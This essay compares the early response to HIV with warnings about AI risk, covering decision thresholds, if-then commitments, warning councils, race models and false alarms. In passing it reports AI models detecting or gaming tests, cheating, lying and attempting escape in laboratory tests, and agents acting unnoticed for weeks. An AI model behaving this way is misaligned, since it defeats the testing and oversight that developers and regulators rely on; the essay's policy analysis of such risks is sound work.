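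Their objection to probabilities is stronger against expensive measures than cheap ones. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $100 billion, and a reporting rule would cost $10 million and avert 1 per cent of the harm. The action threshold for the rule, *C*/(*eH*), is 1 per cent. For a six-month halt in development that cost $50 billion and averted half the harm, the threshold is 100 per cent. Someone who can only put the chance of catastrophe between 2 and 20 per cent should accept the rule and reject the halt. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the threshold for the halt falls to 1 per cent, and the same person should accept both. But the larger catastrophe is presumably less likely, and forecasters disagree most about its probability.

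### If-then commitments

People who disagree about probabilities can still agree in advance on what would change their minds. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to put specific safeguards in place before going further if a model reaches a specified level of ability. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, the company will not release it until outside testers have tried and failed to get round its filters. Someone who doubts that models will reach that level can accept the promise because they expect it will never take effect. Russell Alexander in 1976 and Donald Francis in 1983 both wanted a condition for action set in advance.

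Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models. Most such measures are voluntary. Bengio and colleagues also report that testing has become harder, because models more often detect that they are being tested or exploit loopholes in the test. A company could therefore miss the ability that its plan was supposed to respond to. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons, and released them with extra safeguards. That was a sensible response to an unclear result. But a developer that decides which results require action, runs the test and can rewrite its plan has more freedom than Francis wanted to give the blood banks.

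Some proposals would reduce that freedom. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes agreed risk thresholds and shared incident reports among its priorities. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows from the international rules for banks, and would send an independent group early signs that a model was working against its overseers.

### A weekly council

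An if-then commitment covers only the dangers foreseen when it was written. Jen Easterly's proposal in the Oman Observer for a weekly AI risks council is partly meant to catch the others. Technical leaders from the AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials to discuss incidents, near misses and new abilities, including those of foreign models. They would ask what "most dangerous plausible story" could fit the signs, and what to do if it were true. Each week they would send a classified assessment, with the evidence for and against, to one White House official who could order more tests or take the matter to the president. Easterly says this needs no new law, and that rival companies already shared information about cyberattacks through a similar body at her former agency.

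Such a meeting might have helped in the spring of 1981, when Sandra Ford and Steve Phillips each knew part of what was happening. It would have helped less in May 2026, because OpenAI's own leaders had not put together what their staff had seen.

Looking for the most dangerous story will also produce false alarms. If one meeting in 20 raised a baseless alarm, the chance of at least one in a year of weekly meetings would be 93 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵²). The council would need to keep a record of how its warnings turned out, which Easterly does not propose. She does separate the people who estimate the risk from the official who decides, as the Institute of Medicine recommended, but the companies would help write the estimate, much as blood bankers sat on the FDA's advisory committee. Secrecy could also exclude outsiders with relevant evidence. Anybody could read the CDC's bulletin in 1981, including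 doctors who then recognised their own patients in it.

### When competitors hear the warning

Companies may not believe each other's warnings. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes two competing developers with private warning systems. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. Each may suspect the other of exaggerating the danger, so shared evidence alone does not persuade either to act. Both also set their thresholds for action too high because they fear losing their place in the race, so even a compelling warning fails to produce joint action. Showing only the most alarming evidence makes the problem worse. Warnings are most credible when the rival is nearly able to check them itself.

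A simpler calculation illustrates how much suspicion can matter. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a danger is real, and that a company would warn of a real danger 90 per cent of the time. If a rival believes the company would warn only 5 per cent of the time when there is no danger, a warning should raise the rival's estimate of the danger to 67 per cent. If the rival suspects the company would warn half the time when there is no danger, the estimate should rise only to 17 per cent.

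A warning can also backfire when the rival believes it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software, and it restricted access to the model while others fixed them. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) assumes that such a warning is accurate and that more advanced laboratories make more of these discoveries, so the warning also suggests that its sender is ahead.

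In Ding's model, *b* is what a laboratory gains by warning. If its rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses *K*₁ and a less advanced one loses *K*₂. A share *q* of dangerous findings come from advanced laboratories, and the rival finds it worth speeding up if it thinks the chance that the sender is advanced is at least *u*. When *q* is larger than *u*, the rival speeds up after a warning with probability

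*b*/[*K*₁ + (1 − *q*)*u*(*K*₁ − *K*₂)/(*q* − *u*)],

up to a maximum of 1. With *b* = 2, *K*₁ = 3, *K*₂ = 1, *q* = 0.6 and *u* = 0.4, that is 43 per cent. If a government raised the reward for warning by half, laboratories would issue half as many warnings again, but the rival would speed up after 65 per cent of them. Paying companies to report dangers could thus intensify the race. Ding also finds that if a laboratory's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt everyone, its warnings still reduce the overall risk.

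Neither model has been checked against what companies do. Ding acknowledges that public records can't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

### Would any event be enough?

In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that a limited disaster would end the argument, as some people expect. By August 2025 models had cheated, lied and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and the response was "a collective shrug". They argue that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any disaster that people survived would come from a weaker system, and companies could say that the remedy was better AI. They note that Covid did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, although a laboratory leak was a possible cause. They want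 governments to halt the development of more powerful AI now.

In *The Lemoine Effect*, on the same website, they add that the most easily alarmed people raise each alarm too early. Others rightly dismiss it, then keep dismissing it after it has become true. They named the effect after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that a chatbot was sentient. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of a winner-takes-all race. In the model, a limited disaster changes little unless it leads to new rules, such as liability for damage, that change what the competitors stand to gain.

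"A collective shrug" no longer describes the response well. OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold after the Hugging Face intrusion. That is far less than Yudkowsky and Soares want, but it was a real sacrifice in response to a warning. *Warning shots a theory* argues that action does not depend on a catastrophe, because concern has been growing without one and has grown very quickly since the start of 2026.

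Other technologies give mixed evidence. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists 12 events or types of event, and the size of the response often had little to do with the amount of harm. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 caused no measurable harm, yet it reinforced a tightening of safety rules that was already under way. The possibility that Covid came from a laboratory produced no significant change in policy. Scientists had predicted damage to the ozone layer before they found the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible. Preparation may have mattered more than the size of the shock, though 12 examples cannot establish that. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends relatively cheap steps now that would let governments restrain AI later if they needed to.

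### Where HIV is a fair guide

There seems to be no published comparison of the early response to HIV with the response to AI risk. The closest is *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), which uses Covid to argue that even a gradual arrival of powerful AI could go badly. Western governments had at least a month's warning of Covid, and most failed to stock up on protective equipment. The comparison below is therefore new, and specialists have not yet reviewed it.

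HIV is a better comparison than Covid for AI harm that stays hidden. OpenAI, for example, took weeks to recognise what its own agents were doing. But the delay before HIV caused illness was a property of the infection that researchers could eventually measure, while the delay at OpenAI depended mostly on when somebody looked. The formula for estimating hidden infections therefore has no equivalent for AI. The early HIV years support the general point that few known harms are weak evidence of safety, but they cannot be used to estimate how many hidden problems to expect.

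The conflict of interest is a closer match, since AI companies, like the blood banks, judge the risks of what they supply. Officials who oversee AI are in a weaker position than the CDC was, because the CDC got its case reports from doctors who did not work for the blood banks.

Some statements about AI also treat a lack of proof as a sign of safety. Like Kenneth Clarke's "no conclusive proof", Lofgren's "little scientific evidence" is weak because neither phrase indicates how likely the harm is. But Clarke's own officials thought blood probably carried AIDS, while AI researchers in 2024 had no comparable agreement about the risk of mass casualties from AI. The opposite phrase, that a company "cannot rule out" a danger, is just as uninformative because it is true of any probability above zero.

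Factor concentrate is a better parallel for AI than the epidemic as a whole, because the virus had no users and benefited nobody. The concentrate was a valuable product that patients did not want to give up, its manufacturers knew more about it than regulators did, and the alternatives were less convenient.

### Where it is a poor guide

AI incidents have no single case definition like the one the CDC used to count AIDS patients, and a model that cheats on a test may have little in common with one that breaks into a server.

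What doctors learned about HIV's spread in 1983 was also still true in 1993, even though the virus mutates quickly. A reassuring AI test, by contrast, can be out of date within months. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before, and newer models have since gone much further. But developers can copy a model, run the same test a thousand times and switch the model off, none of which doctors could do with an epidemic.

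The most important difference is that AIDS had already killed people. By March 1983 officials knew of hundreds of deaths, and the open questions were how the disease spread and how far. Nobody has seen an AI system cause a catastrophe, so people who fear one have to argue from behaviour in tests and minor incidents. Their position is more like that of the CDC's advisers in March 1976, who had seen only one small outbreak. Even those advisers could point to the 1918 pandemic as an example of what they feared.

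A warning about AI might also prompt a competitor to move faster, whereas warnings about HIV did not make the virus spread faster. The early HIV years are therefore a much better guide to dangers that have already appeared on a small scale, such as hacking by AI agents, than to the loss of human control over AI.

### The alarms that proved false

People remember the warnings about HIV because they were right. Casper and colleagues also choose precedents where the danger was real: tobacco, acid rain, ozone depletion and climate change. A fair comparison would include false alarms, such as the swine flu scare of 1976, the forecast that AIDS would kill one in five heterosexual Americans, and the recalls of blood products over classic Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. It would also include warnings that people applied to the wrong thing. AI Impacts notes that mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly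 the sheep had little relevance to genetically modified crops, but opposition to the crops rose sharply in many European countries soon afterwards and helped bring about lasting restrictions.

AI has had false alarms too. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to produce disinformation and spam. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Although the warning was wrong about GPT-2, criminals now use much better models for fraud and blackmail. Other warnings remain unsettled. For example, the trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to confirm or dismiss the warning that AI could help novices make biological weapons.

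Nobody seems to have compiled a full list of past warnings about AI and their outcomes, so there is no good estimate of how often such warnings prove right. If one in 20 did, officials who acted on all of them would take 20 precautions for each one that was needed. That would be worthwhile only if each precaution cost less than a twentieth of the harm it could avert. Asking blood donors about their sexual history would easily have met that standard, but the swine flu vaccination programme would not, because it was worthwhile only if the warning had at least about a 7 per cent chance of being right.
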